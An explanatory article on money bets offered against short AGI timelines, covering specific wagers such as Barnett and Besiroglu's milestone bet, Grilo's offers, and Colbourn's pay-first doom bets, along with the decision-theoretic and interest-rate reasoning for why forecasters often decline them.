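# Money bets against short AGI timelines, and why forecasters who expect AGI soon often decline them

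## What bets have been offered against short AGI timelines, and how did forecasters respond?

Since 2022, a handful of people who doubt that advanced AI is close have offered money bets to people who think it is. The bets are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do, or about some consequence that AGI ought to have. Forecasters define AGI differently, so a prediction of "AGI by 2027" means little until the forecaster says what would count. A person's "timelines" are their beliefs about when AGI will arrive, and someone with short timelines expects it within a few years. Many AI researchers have given much later dates. By one analysis of a large 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that machines would be able to do every task and occupation by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103.

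Forecasters often summarize their timelines with a median date, by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. A median of 2027 is a weaker claim than it sounds, because the forecaster thinks a later date is just as likely as an earlier one.

If someone stakes $1 to win $2 and has probability p of winning, the bet's expected value is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1 dollars, which is zero when p is 1/3. More generally, a person who risks an amount a to win an amount b breaks even at a probability of a/(a + b) and gains on average if their probability is higher. With equal stakes, the break-even probability is 1/2. An even-money bet that ends on a forecaster's own median date therefore has an expected value of zero for that forecaster, who would gain on average only with a later deadline.

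People treat bets as a test of belief because ordinary forecasts take little effort to make and are easy to reinterpret afterwards. A bet needs a date, a definition and a sum that the loser pays. In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which Barnett described as a way of asking people who make radical claims why they don't bet on them. Vasco Grilo, who has made many such offers since, concluded more harshly that people probably don't take his bets because they don't actually believe in short timelines.

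### The 2022 offer

Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against a claim made on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The claim's author saw a more than 30% chance that AI was only three to seven years from extremely dangerous capabilities, and wanted the leaders of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, to raise the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu thought this was strongly overstated.

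The sceptics offered a bet on seven milestones rather than on AGI itself, at even odds that no more than one would happen by 1 January 2026. Four were test results: more than 80% on every subject in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam; more than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems; more than 80% on the hardest programming problems in a collection called APPS; and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The fifth was a training run of more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or one that used $1 billion worth of computing at cloud prices. The last two were a robot that could reliably wash and put away dishes at close to human speed, and Tesla driving software that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. They also offered a version for people who wanted longer, which ran to 2030 at 3:1 odds in the sceptics' favour.

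Two people accepted bets. Tomás B., a LessWrong user, put $500 against $500 on the 2026 version. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 to win $500 on the 2030 version, so he needed a 75% chance of winning to break even. The sceptics needed only a 25% chance, so Barnett took that bet even though he put his chance of losing above 50%.

Someone objected in the comments, using the same arithmetic, that a person who sees a 30% chance of dangerous AI within seven years has no obvious reason to take a bet that requires 75% confidence, so the original author could have refused it without being inconsistent. Barnett and Besiroglu replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be near should consider them much more than 30% likely, and that the 2026 version was at even odds anyway.

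Neither bet ran to its deadline. After a jump in MATH scores, Barnett downloaded the problems, found many of them easy, and cut his estimate of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He conceded on 16 March 2023, saying he had not lost yet but very probably would. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023, and one of the winners reported that both had paid. In early 2025, traders on the prediction market site Manifold gave the sceptics an 8% chance in the market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2026?*

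In his retrospective, Barnett still defended only one of the bet's seven milestones, the dishwashing robot. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the 80% threshold was lower than it looked. About four fifths of the MATH problems needed no real mathematical insight. Programs could pass the APPS tests without being correct, and continued growth in training runs would have been enough to meet the computing milestone. Barnett was surprised that more people had not bet against him. One reader wondered whether the low number of takers "says something about actual beliefs vs talked about beliefs", but Barnett thought few people had looked closely enough at the benchmarks to see how weak they were.

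The sceptics lost on the pace of benchmark progress but conceded much less about AGI. Barnett's median date for AI that radically transforms the human condition moved from about 2070 to 2047, a large shift but still far from short timelines. Proxy bets, which are on something measurable that AGI is supposed to bring or require, usually have this problem. The two sides may disagree about how closely the proxy is tied to AGI, and the outcome does not settle that disagreement.

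### Grilo and Jurkovic

Grilo writes on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, and thinks short timelines are badly mistaken. Grilo (2024), *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, describes his first large bet, made with Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI. Grilo paid first, and Colbourn owes him a larger sum at the end of 2027 if people are still around. Grilo then looked for other bets.

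In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, published on 22 December 2024, Nikola Jurkovic gave a median of 2027 for AGI, defined as an AI system able to do 95% of the remote labour that existed in 2022. The post advised people who wanted to plan around short timelines, for whom Jurkovic had led several workshops.

Grilo replied two days later by asking for Jurkovic's median date for a different event, the arrival of superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human ability), as defined on the forecasting site Metaculus. If the median was in 2027, Grilo would happily bet that superintelligent AI would not arrive before the end of that year. Jurkovic answered the same day that the median was around mid-2029, largely because of the chance of treaties, pauses, sabotage or war.

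So the two dates were about eighteen months apart, and the original offer was dropped. A person can consistently expect AGI by the end of 2027 and think superintelligence unlikely by then. Jurkovic's post also treated AGI and superintelligence as separate stages, with AI systems doing most of the research in between.

On 25 December Grilo asked whether Jurkovic would take a bet like the one with Colbourn, ending in mid-2029, and added that some people thought a forecaster with Jurkovic's views would do better to borrow from a bank. Jurkovic called the offer "epistemically virtuous" but declined "for now", being unsure whether people would be alive after superintelligence and whether money, property and agreements would still matter. Jurkovic also thought that people working on AI safety should avoid debt, since it could keep them from holding a security clearance. Jurkovic's post had already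 said that the use of money after superintelligence was unclear before anyone mentioned a bet, so that doubt was not invented to decline the offer.

Grilo made another offer on 4 January 2025, this time with no upfront payment. He would pay Jurkovic $10,000 if the Metaculus question resolved with a date by the end of 2029. Otherwise, Jurkovic would pay him the same amount, with either payment adjusted for inflation. The deadline was six months after Jurkovic's median, so Jurkovic's own forecast implied a somewhat better than even chance of winning. Grilo was also willing to move the deadline later to compensate for the risk that a winner would never collect. The thread contains no reply from Jurkovic to this offer.

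In November 2025, when asked whether the AGI median was still 2027, Jurkovic said it was closer to 2030. In a note added to the post on 12 February 2026, Jurkovic put it at the end of 2029 and explained that the forecasts for 2025 had been a bit too bullish and had translated into smaller effects on the world than expected. The note gives no new date for superintelligence. If the gap between AGI and superintelligence were still eighteen months, the superintelligence median would now fall in mid-2031, and a bet ending in 2029 would have looked poor to Jurkovic little more than a year after Grilo proposed it. This supports the decision to pass on the bet, but it doesn't show how firmly Jurkovic held the earlier view in December 2024.

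### The open offer of January 2025

A few days after the last message to Jurkovic, Grilo made a similar offer to anyone with timelines far shorter than the typical AI expert's. The bet again depended on the Metaculus question about superintelligent AI, now with a deadline at the end of 2028. If the question resolved unambiguously by then, Grilo would pay $10,000 within the following month. If it had not resolved, the other person would pay him $10,000 in January 2029. An ambiguous resolution would cancel the bet. He set the amounts in January 2025 dollars, adjusted by the US consumer price index, so that inflation would not favour either side.

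With equal stakes, the bet was worth taking only for someone who thought superintelligence was more than 50% likely within four years. Even Jurkovic, whose AGI forecast was among the more aggressive on the forum, did not think it was that likely. Grilo acknowledged that the terms were neutral only for someone whose median was the end of 2028, and only if both sides were equally likely to be paid. He was willing to agree on a later date with anyone who needed one.

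Grilo also wanted to raise money for animal welfare organisations, and planned to give them any winnings. He considers them far more cost-effective than work on AI risk, and said so when Yanni Kyriacos, another forum member, asked why anyone with $10,000 to spare would bet it instead of giving it to AI safety. Grilo also replied that when winners donate their profits, a bet moves money in expectation from the loser's preferred causes to the winner's. A forecaster who is confident of winning should like that, since they would expect the money to go to AI safety. It has little appeal for a forecaster who is nearly indifferent at the odds on offer, and who would have to tie up money they could donate today.

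Nobody took the offer in the discussion that followed. Some commenters objected to the wording of the Metaculus question, others questioned the value of money won after superintelligence, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested different terms under which Grilo would pay first. Grilo had meanwhile been writing privately to prominent people who worry about AI and reported "no success so far". He did not say whom he had asked, what terms he had offered or how many had replied, so it is hard to infer more from his remark than the lack of a deal.

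### The unemployment bet

Grilo got a more favorable response when he offered to bet on unemployment instead of superintelligence. On 8 May 2025, in a comment under *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a post about a wager between two other people, he said he was also open to betting against large unemployment. David Manheim replied that he would certainly bet on higher unemployment in the United States by 2027, in part because of automation by AI. Manheim is a superforecaster, a title the company Good Judgment gives to people with outstanding records in its forecasting work. His median forecast for the unemployment rate in 2027 was above 6%, while Grilo's was about 4%.

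Grilo (2025), in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$…*, describes a bet on US unemployment. Grilo will donate $2,000 to an organisation of Manheim's choice in January 2028 if the US unemployment rate, as reported in the Federal Reserve's public database, averages more than 8% over the twelve months of 2027. Otherwise Manheim will donate $1,000 to one of Grilo's choice. Grilo had first suggested $10,000 against $5,000. Manheim accepted the odds but cut the stakes to a fifth, and they agreed the bet on 19 May.

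Grilo risks $2,000 to direct $1,000, so he expects to gain only if he thinks the chance that unemployment will stay at or below 8% is above 2,000/(2,000 + 1,000), or 2/3. Manheim expects to gain if he thinks the chance that it will exceed 8% is above 1/3. Grilo's post at first gave his own threshold as 1/3, until a reader pointed out the mistake.

Unemployment averaged 4.0% in 2024 and stayed between 4.0% and 4.4% from January to September 2025. To win, Manheim therefore needs it to roughly double and stay high for a full year. He bet partly because he was pessimistic about the US economy and partly because his timelines had shortened, so the bet is at best a partial test of beliefs about AI.

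The AI researcher Thomas Kwa said he would side with Grilo on this bet. He argued that even if AGI came soon, too little time remained before mid-2027 for it to put that many people out of work, especially with robotics lagging behind. He added that "2029 could be a different story", and Grilo offered him the same bet for 2029, at $10,000 against $5,000. Kwa declined because he had no strong view on short timelines or on unemployment. He also pointed out that if Grilo would give 2:1 for 2029, Manheim should have been able to get 3:1 or better for 2027.

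Kwa then listed some things he did believe, including a more than 25% chance that world energy consumption would grow by a quarter within a single year before 2035, which would be a sign of explosive economic growth. Grilo offered to bet $12,000 against Kwa's $4,000 on almost exactly that. Kwa would break even at a probability of 4,000/16,000, or 25%, which was the very bottom of the range he had named. At 35%, his expected profit would be $1,600, with payment due in 2035.

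Kwa thought the bet was favourable but declined it. He said that financial markets would probably give better odds on something so unlikely, and that he was "not the best buyer of short timelines". He would consider a smaller bet at even odds on the same event happening before 2045, and suggested that Grilo try Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had co-written the *AI 2027* scenario. Grilo tagged Lifland and offered him the same terms on 13 September 2025, but Lifland has not replied in the thread.

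### Offers and replies in 2026

More than twenty comments posted between January and July 2026 link to the Colbourn bet. In many of them, Grilo repeated that he was open to bets of up to $10,000 against short timelines "or what they supposedly imply". By then he usually left the terms open and asked whether the other person could think of a bet that would benefit both of them. An open invitation is easier to ignore than an offer with stated terms, and it leaves the other person to find a suitable bet.

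In January he put the question to Ajeya Cotra, a well-known forecaster of AI progress, under a post of her predictions for the year. Cotra had given a 10% chance to the near-full automation of AI research by the end of 2026 and 5% to AI that outdoes the world's top experts in every field. By those estimates, she would lose money on average if she bet on either at even odds. Forum staff had copied the post from another site and warned that she might not see the comments.

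In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Stefan Schubert (2026) argued that rapid growth in AI companies' revenue and steady gains on benchmarks had shifted the burden of proof onto people who expect very long timelines. Grilo said on 13 May that he liked the post and asked about a bet, but Schubert does not appear to have answered. He had argued that human-level AI within a few decades is no longer speculative, and a person can believe that without wanting to bet on any date in the next few years.

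Sometimes the person Grilo asked largely agreed with him. He commented twice in June 2026 in the discussion of *In praise of job destruction*. The participant who replied about bets was highly uncertain about timelines but did not expect AI to displace more than about 20% of current jobs in developed countries within ten years. In another thread, a commenter rejected any bet that paid out only after AGI but was still discussing one in which Grilo would pay at the start.

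Another sceptic, the essayist Freddie deBoer, offered a wager in February 2026 to Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*. According to the terms reproduced in *zeshen's shortform*, deBoer wins only if the US economy still looks broadly normal on 14 February 2029 by all of several measures. Unemployment must be no higher than 18%, at least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 must be in the labour force, and output must be between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level. The terms also limit productivity growth and require that no official occupational category has lost half its jobs.

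Each of these limits is very wide, but deBoer has to be right about all of them, so the wager is more generous to the other side than any one limit would be alone. A Manifold market on whether deBoer would win if Alexander agreed to the original terms stood at 61% that month. zeshen would have backed deBoer on everything except the clause about occupations, because some of the categories are so small that one of them could easily lose half its jobs.

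## Is money won after AGI worth too little to bet for?

Under Grilo's January 2025 bet, a forecaster with short timelines either wins $10,000 shortly after superintelligent AI arrives or pays the same sum in January 2029, when the world is presumably still fairly ordinary. Many people with short timelines think the winnings would do them much less good than the loss would do them harm.

Vojta, a commenter with this view, told Grilo that the terms looked bad even for a selfish person with short timelines, because many such people also expect superintelligent AI to be bad news and might not be alive to collect if they won. Nikola Jurkovic had also raised doubts about survival, money, property rights and agreements when declining Grilo's earlier offer.

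A person can have any one of four worries about winning such a bet without having the others. The winner might be dead, or might live in a world so rich that another $10,000 is of little use. A new government, or an AI in charge of the economy, might not recognise wealth from before AGI. The loser might also not pay, especially if no court is left to make him.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, raised this objection before Grilo made his offers, in *How can I bet on short timelines* (2020). He thought there was about a 50% chance of reaching the "point of no return" by 2030, after which it would be too late to change how AI turns out. Money was valuable to him only before that point, so a bet that paid afterwards was worth roughly nothing to him at any odds. When someone asked whether he would still want money for himself and his family if the decline was slow, he answered that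 he would probably get by on whatever he had left.

### How likely a win has to be

Suppose both sides stake $1. Let p be the forecaster's chance of winning, q the chance that a winner actually collects, and v the value of a dollar after winning relative to a dollar after losing. Assume that the forecaster always pays after a loss. The average gain is then p × q × v and the average cost is 1 − p, so the bet is worth taking only if

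pqv > 1 − p, which rearranges to p > 1/(1 + qv).

If q and v are both 1, this gives the usual 50%. The table shows what happens when the chance of collecting is 80%.

| Value of a dollar after winning (v) | Chance of winning needed at even money | Odds needed by someone with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 1.25 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 93% | 12.5 to 1 |
| 0 | no acceptable bet | no acceptable odds |

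For the last column, a forecaster who stakes $1 to win b dollars breaks even when pqvb = 1 − p. If p = 0.5, q = 0.8 and v = 0.5, then 0.2b = 0.5 and b = 2.5, so Grilo would have to stake $25,000 against the forecaster's $10,000.

Only the product qv matters, so a forecaster can treat the risk of death as either a lower chance of collecting or a lower average value of money, as long as they count it once. Someone who thinks superintelligence is 50% likely to kill them, and has no other doubts, has a qv of 0.5 and needs a 67% chance of winning.

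The p in the formula is the chance of winning the bet as written, which can be lower than the chance of superintelligence. A LessWrong commenter imagined a system that exists in 2027 but isn't recognised as superintelligent until 2030, in which case Grilo would win despite having been wrong. Metaculus might also shut down or reword the question. Grilo was willing to cancel the bet if the criteria changed, but that would not help if recognition came late.

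### Belief and value in the same price

Economists call preferences like these state-dependent, because the value of money depends on which state of the world occurs. Betting odds are a good guide to what someone believes when a dollar is worth the same to them in every outcome. Otherwise, the odds reflect the probability they assign to each outcome multiplied by the value of a dollar in that outcome.

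A forecaster who thinks superintelligence by the deadline is 60% likely, is certain of being paid after winning, and values a dollar won half as much as a dollar lost would refuse an even-odds bet. For each dollar staked, the average gain is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and the average loss 0.40. Someone who thinks superintelligence by then is 43% likely and values money equally in both outcomes would accept and refuse the same odds, so nobody could tell the two apart from their bets.

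Kadane and Winkler analysed this problem in their 1988 paper *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, which compared three ways of getting an expert to reveal a probability: lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes. If the expert's utility is not linear in money, all three methods work reliably only when the expert has no other stake in the event. Scoring rules and promissory notes also require payoffs close to zero.

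Few events, if any, give people a larger stake outside the bet than the arrival of superintelligent AI. A smaller bet is easier to afford but doesn't solve this problem, because if a dollar is worth half as much after a win, this is true whether the bet is $10 or $10,000.

Belief can be separated from value, but it takes more than one cash offer. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) derives both together from hypothetical preferences, meaning what a person would choose if the states had given probabilities. A sceptic could do something similar by asking what odds the forecaster would want if superintelligence by the deadline were known to be exactly 50% likely. If the answer is 2.5 to 1 and the forecaster's real minimum is 1.67 to 1, dividing the second figure by the first removes qv and leaves (1 − p)/p = 0.67, so p is 60%. However,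 the forecaster stakes no money on the hypothetical answer, and the reason for betting was to avoid relying on such answers. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) proposes an experimental design for the same purpose. Grilo's offers include nothing of this kind.

### Moving the deadline

Grilo answered Vojta by suggesting a later end date for the bet. In his example, the bet ends on the date by which the forecaster thinks superintelligence is 60% likely to have arrived. The forecaster has an 80% chance of collecting after a win and is certain to pay after a loss. The expected profit is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.08, or 8% of the stake. Grilo conceded that no date would work for someone pessimistic enough about being paid after superintelligence, but he thought some forecasters were less pessimistic.

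The arithmetic is right, but the example sets v at 1. If a dollar is worth half as much after winning, the same bet has an expected loss of 16% of the stake, and it breaks even only at a v of about 0.83. Grilo warned in his original post that the bet would be worse for donors who expected their best opportunities to be less cost-effective after a win, but he didn't account for this in the example.

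In principle, a late enough deadline can make the bet worth taking for any qv above zero, provided the forecaster is sure enough that superintelligence will come eventually. With q at 0.8 and v at 0.5, the forecaster must be more than 71% confident that it will arrive before the deadline. If v is 0.1 instead, the threshold rises to 93%, and the deadline could be very far off, since a treaty or a war, for example, might delay superintelligence for a long time. Willingness to take a bet that ends decades from now is weak evidence of whether someone expects superintelligence soon.

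Grilo suggested only a small adjustment for Jurkovic because he thought the two sides' chances of collecting differed only slightly. If Jurkovic gave a 55% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2029, the deadline Grilo proposed, the bet would be worth taking only with a qv above 0.82. Fairly mild doubts are enough to bring qv below that. Someone who is 90% confident that each of Jurkovic's four doubts is unfounded, and treats them as independent, gets 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

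### What money might buy

People disagree a lot about whether v is low. Elon Musk told The Economist that "Money won't matter in 2036", because he expects goods to become extremely cheap (Fortune, 2026). Michael Saylor, the billionaire founder of the software firm Strategy, doubts it and replied that not everyone gets a house in the Hamptons or a private jet (Fortune, 2026).

In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, L Rudolf L (2024) argues that money will become more useful, partly because it will buy talent more easily. Talent is surprisingly hard to buy today because outstanding people are rare, hard to identify and often not for sale. Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had much better funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX has dominated it. Once AI can replace human labour, anyone with enough money will be able to run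 copies of the best AI researcher. L Rudolf L also expects prices to survive unless one AI system plans the whole economy, since even a very rich world has limited resources to allocate.

Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion from growth theory in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Owners of capital in developed countries have historically received 20% to 40% of national income, partly because extra machines have limited use without extra workers. If machines can do all the work, that share rises towards 100%. Without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dos Capital* that economic arguments about AI often depend on unstated assumptions, some of them false.

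Kokotajlo also replied to L Rudolf L's essay. He accepted that an economy with AGI might still use money, but argued that saving now to spend later was a bad strategy. War, redistribution or a loss of human control could wipe out savings. If the savings survived, a person might buy a planet for the price of a house, but a whole planet is not much better to live on than half of one.

A bet pays a fixed sum, which can become unimportant to the winner even if capital becomes very powerful. In an example from Scott Alexander's *Open Thread 415*, the economy grows a hundredfold and $25,000 in stocks becomes $2.5 million. Winning Grilo's $10,000 would then add 0.4% to the owner's wealth. Without that growth, losing $10,000 would take 40% of the original savings. On the common assumption that a dollar's value is inversely proportional to wealth, v is around 0.01, and an even-money bet is worth taking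 only if the chance of winning is above 99%.

Economic research also supports this reasoning. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that in every mainstream economic model the risk of extinction from AI would raise real interest rates, because people who expect to die have less reason to save. People who expect to become much richer also have less reason to save, and the paper finds that rates have historically been higher before periods of faster growth.

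*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Alexander, 2025) lists other ways early wealth might not matter. AI might kill everyone or make property meaningless, or there might be almost nothing left to buy. Alexander also thought it "pretty likely" that governments would tax large fortunes away. A year later, in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he described futures where oligarchs take over as a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and plenty. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts the main proposals for universal redistribution. A generous scheme would lower v further, since everyone would already have plenty.

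The best argument I would expect a selfish bettor to find persuasive is about lifespan.

Money could be worth a lot after AGI if wealth from before AGI turns into permanent claims on space. 1,000 galaxies could sustain roughly 1,000 times as much life as one, according to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* (2026), a reply to a scenario in which this happens, and extra years of life may not lose their value the way extra houses do. But the reply places that scenario at the 95th to 99th percentile of how well things might go, so a bettor would need to value money enormously there to make up for all the futures in which it is worth little.

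### If AGI comes first

Most of these arguments are about superintelligence, which Grilo's offers depend on. AGI could arrive earlier, leaving a period when banks, courts and charities still work. Jurkovic suggested in a 2024 post that money would probably be useful during that period, for new opportunities to steer events. A dollar could then be worth more after a win than after a loss. With v at 2 and q at 0.8, an even-money bet needs only a 38% chance of winning.

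A bet that paid out on AGI or an earlier milestone might therefore suit someone who would refuse Grilo's. One commenter willing to bet against Barnett and Besiroglu dismissed the objection on the grounds that the bet was only about frightening progress towards an AI takeoff.

How much this helps depends on the gap between AGI and superintelligence, which Jurkovic's 2024 forecasts put at about eighteen months. On 17 November 2026 Jurkovic moved the AGI median back to around the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. On the same assumption, Jurkovic now suggests a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence. These dates would leave months at most to use the money. They would also make Grilo's old 2029 offer look like a probable win if no slowdown happens, so the decision would depend more on the value of the winnings than on the timeline.

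### Giving now or later

For someone who plans to donate the winnings, v depends on how much good a donated dollar does. Grilo assumes that this amount changes little over time, because donors have a reason to move money to the years when it does more good. If Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, thought its grants in 2025 would do more good than those in 2029, it should spend more in 2025 until the difference disappeared.

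A commenter answered that Open Philanthropy seemed short of staff to make technical AI grants, so individual donors might currently find good opportunities that it would only get to in later years. Grilo replied that Open Philanthropy should then spend more on staff, and that anyone who expected its grants to become less effective was implying it had made a mistake. The commenter may well be right about the staff shortage, since a funder can have plenty of money and still struggle to hire.

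Grilo has better evidence for his own causes. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he cites Lewis Bollard's expectation that Open Philanthropy's farmed animal welfare grants will become only slightly less cost-effective, if at all, through January 2028. This forecast doesn't carry over to AI safety.

Yanni Kyriacos suggests giving the $10,000 to AI safety instead, and a donor who would otherwise have to keep it in reserve would find it hard to do more good by betting. In Grilo's example, the reserve plus the expected profit comes to $10,800. Leaving interest aside, betting does more good than giving now only if donations lose less than about 7% of their effectiveness by the time the bet ends. Donors with enough other savings could do both, but the bet itself would still have to be worth taking.

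A commenter on L Rudolf L's essay estimated the difference by supposing that another $10 billion for AI safety would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, so $1 million would cut it by about one in a million. The commenter guessed that saving the $1 million to give after AGI would be worth about a hundredth as much, but said other reasonable inputs could reverse the answer. If AI safety donations in a 2029 without superintelligence are still as useful as they are today, v is again about 0.01 on that estimate.

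Grilo's argument about moving money between years doesn't solve this problem. A funder can shift spending from 2029 to 2025, but v compares two versions of the same period, one with superintelligence and one without. AI safety donations are probably much more useful in the version without superintelligence, which is also where a forecaster who takes Grilo's bet has to pay.

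## Can the sceptic pay first and be repaid later?

Money won after AGI may be worth little, so the sceptic can pay the forecaster at the start. The forecaster can then spend the money before AGI arrives, and repays a larger sum if the predicted event hasn't happened by a set date. In a 2012 post for the economics site Econlib, the economist Garett Jones called this "uninsurance", because the seller collects a premium up front and pays out only if things turn out fine. Jones thought that someone who expected disaster within twelve years could take $1 from an optimist and promise to repay $2 with collateral, or perhaps $4 without it. These terms amount to about 6% and 12% interest a year, and the higher rate compensates the optimist for the risk that the forecaster never repays.

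Another economist, Bryan Caplan, made the best-known bet of this kind in January 2017. He paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky must pay him back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless non-aligned AI (roughly, AI that is not under human control) ends the world before 1 January 2030. The world counts as ended only if no biological humans are left on the Earth's surface.

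Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had a perfect public betting record. Yudkowsky proposed the bet half as a joke, to use Caplan's record to help the world survive, and wrote that it did not necessarily reflect a strong view of his own. Caplan described it as mainly a bet on real interest rates (rates after inflation) rather than AI. Doubling money in thirteen years takes a yearly return of 2^(1/13) − 1, or about 5.5%, and he was betting that real rates would stay below that.

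### Colbourn's bets

Greg Colbourn has since agreed to at least three deals with the same structure. In 2024 Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, and Colbourn owes €20,000 in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) describes a similar deal from March 2025, in which bruce, an EA Forum user, donated $5,000 to PauseAI US and Colbourn promised two later payments, each due only if more than a billion people are alive at the time.

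Caplan made the third deal and announced it on 21 April 2026 in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026). He wrote that nobody else had tried to make the 2017 bet with him until then, but Colbourn had mentioned trying to interest him in 2024.

| Deal | Paid at the start | Owed if people survive, adjusted for inflation | Real yearly interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in January 2030 | 5.5% |
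| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in January 2028 | 21% |
| bruce and Colbourn, 2025 | $5,000 | $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028 | about 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 in January 2030 | 21% |

Each deal is a loan that the lender forgives if the predicted disaster happens. The last column shows what the loan costs the forecaster if it doesn't. The 2025 terms, which bruce thought offered less favourable odds than Grilo's, have almost the same yearly cost. Colbourn repays only one and a half times the original sum, but he repays part of it much sooner. His first instalment was due in July 2026, and neither side appears to have said publicly whether he paid it.

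These bets are on extinction, or something close to it, rather than on AGI. If AGI arrives in 2027 and everyone survives, Colbourn still owes Grilo the full €20,000. A forecaster who is 90% sure of AGI by the end of 2027, but thinks it has a 20% chance of killing everyone soon afterwards, therefore gives extinction an 18% chance. If the repayment is double the sum received, breaking even requires a 50% chance of extinction, ignoring interest, so this forecaster should refuse despite having very short timelines.

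When Colbourn agreed to Grilo's bet, he held an unusual combination of views: that AGI was zero to five years away and that it was about 90% likely to lead to doom. Even so, his median date for extinction was slightly later than the bet's January 2028 deadline, and Grilo pointed out that Colbourn therefore expected to lose a little money. Colbourn said he would have been more comfortable with a five-year deadline, but had made an exception to get the first bet of its kind agreed.

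### Why not just borrow?

Scott Sumner, another economist, asked in a comment on Caplan's 2017 post how the bet differed from any other loan. Extinction would cancel every debt, including a mortgage, so a clause waiving repayment in that case is worth nothing to the borrower. A forecaster who wants money now should take the cheapest loan available.

Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, made this case against Colbourn's bet in the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. He argued that Colbourn could borrow €10,000 elsewhere, even at a high interest rate, give it to PauseAI and pay back about €15,000 four years later. He also thought a bet on doom could be good for a forecaster only if they planned to spend all their money before the repayment date. Yudkowsky pressed Colbourn on the same point on X, although he had taken Caplan's $100 himself.

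If Colbourn set aside the repayment from the start, he would have to lock up about €16,700 in 2024 to have €20,000 in January 2028, assuming a real return of 5% a year. He would receive only €10,000, so he would have €6,700 less to spend before the deadline than if he had refused the bet. If he is right about extinction, he would never get to use the locked-up money. He would do better to skip the bet and donate €10,000 of his own.

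A forecaster therefore gains only by spending money they could not otherwise have spent before AGI arrives, such as future earnings or the value of assets that are hard to sell or borrow against.

Colbourn is closer to this position than most people. He has a rental house and substantial investments, but he said banks would not lend to him because he has no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, with no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15%. Even at 15%, a €10,000 loan would have grown to about €16,700 by January 2028, still less than €20,000 plus inflation. But a crypto lender can sell the collateral if its price falls sharply, while Grilo took no collateral.

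Because a few of his start-ups might succeed or crypto might rise, he also expected that, if the world survived, his investments would more than double by the deadline. If they did, selling €10,000 of them in 2024 would have cost him more than the bet. With a 5% return, it would have cost him only about €12,000 by 2028. So whether the bet was better than drawing on his own savings depended on his portfolio's return. Stein-Perlman had already remarked that someone in this position is really betting on high returns to capital.

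Colbourn's other reasons had less to do with the price. He thought that a given sum would do far more good for PauseAI in 2024 than twice as much in 2028, which is a good reason to raise money early, whether through a bet or a loan. He said his major motivation was signalling to the public how seriously he took the risk, which a loan would not have done. He had spent nearly a year on X offering to bet up to $250,000, but only one person accepted, for about $30. He had hoped to find an opponent who dismissed the danger altogether.

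Grilo argued more generally that a forecaster should borrow from banks until further loans become as expensive as the bet, and then take the bet as well. If the bet is better than nothing, cheaper loans are a reason to borrow more rather than to decline the bet.

The reasoning is sound for someone who wants as much money as possible before the deadline. But at 21% above inflation, the forecaster should first use a lot of cheaper credit, all of which comes due if the world survives. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% still has a 50% chance of facing those debts. Caplan nevertheless wrote in 2026 that people who took their pessimism seriously would obviously borrow massively, and that he had never met one who claimed to.

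### The same test in the bond market

Chow and colleagues extend this test to the whole economy. They argue that real interest rates rise when people expect extinction or great wealth. They concluded from the low 30- to 50-year real rates in early 2023 that either transformative AI was unlikely in those decades or markets were radically underestimating how soon it would come.

Real rates have risen since. The US 30-year real rate was 2.75% at the end of March 2026, when Basil Halperin, one of the three authors, spoke to Beckworth (2026, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*). By August it was around 3%, near an 18-year high (Robertson, 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). The ten-year real rate was 2.95% on 3 December (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*).

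Halperin did not think the March figure showed that markets expected transformative AI soon. His benchmark for transformative AI is economic growth of roughly 30% a year. If the value of an extra dollar to someone is inversely proportional to their wealth, each percentage point of expected growth adds about a point to the real interest rate, so investors confident of such growth would demand rates many times higher than today's.

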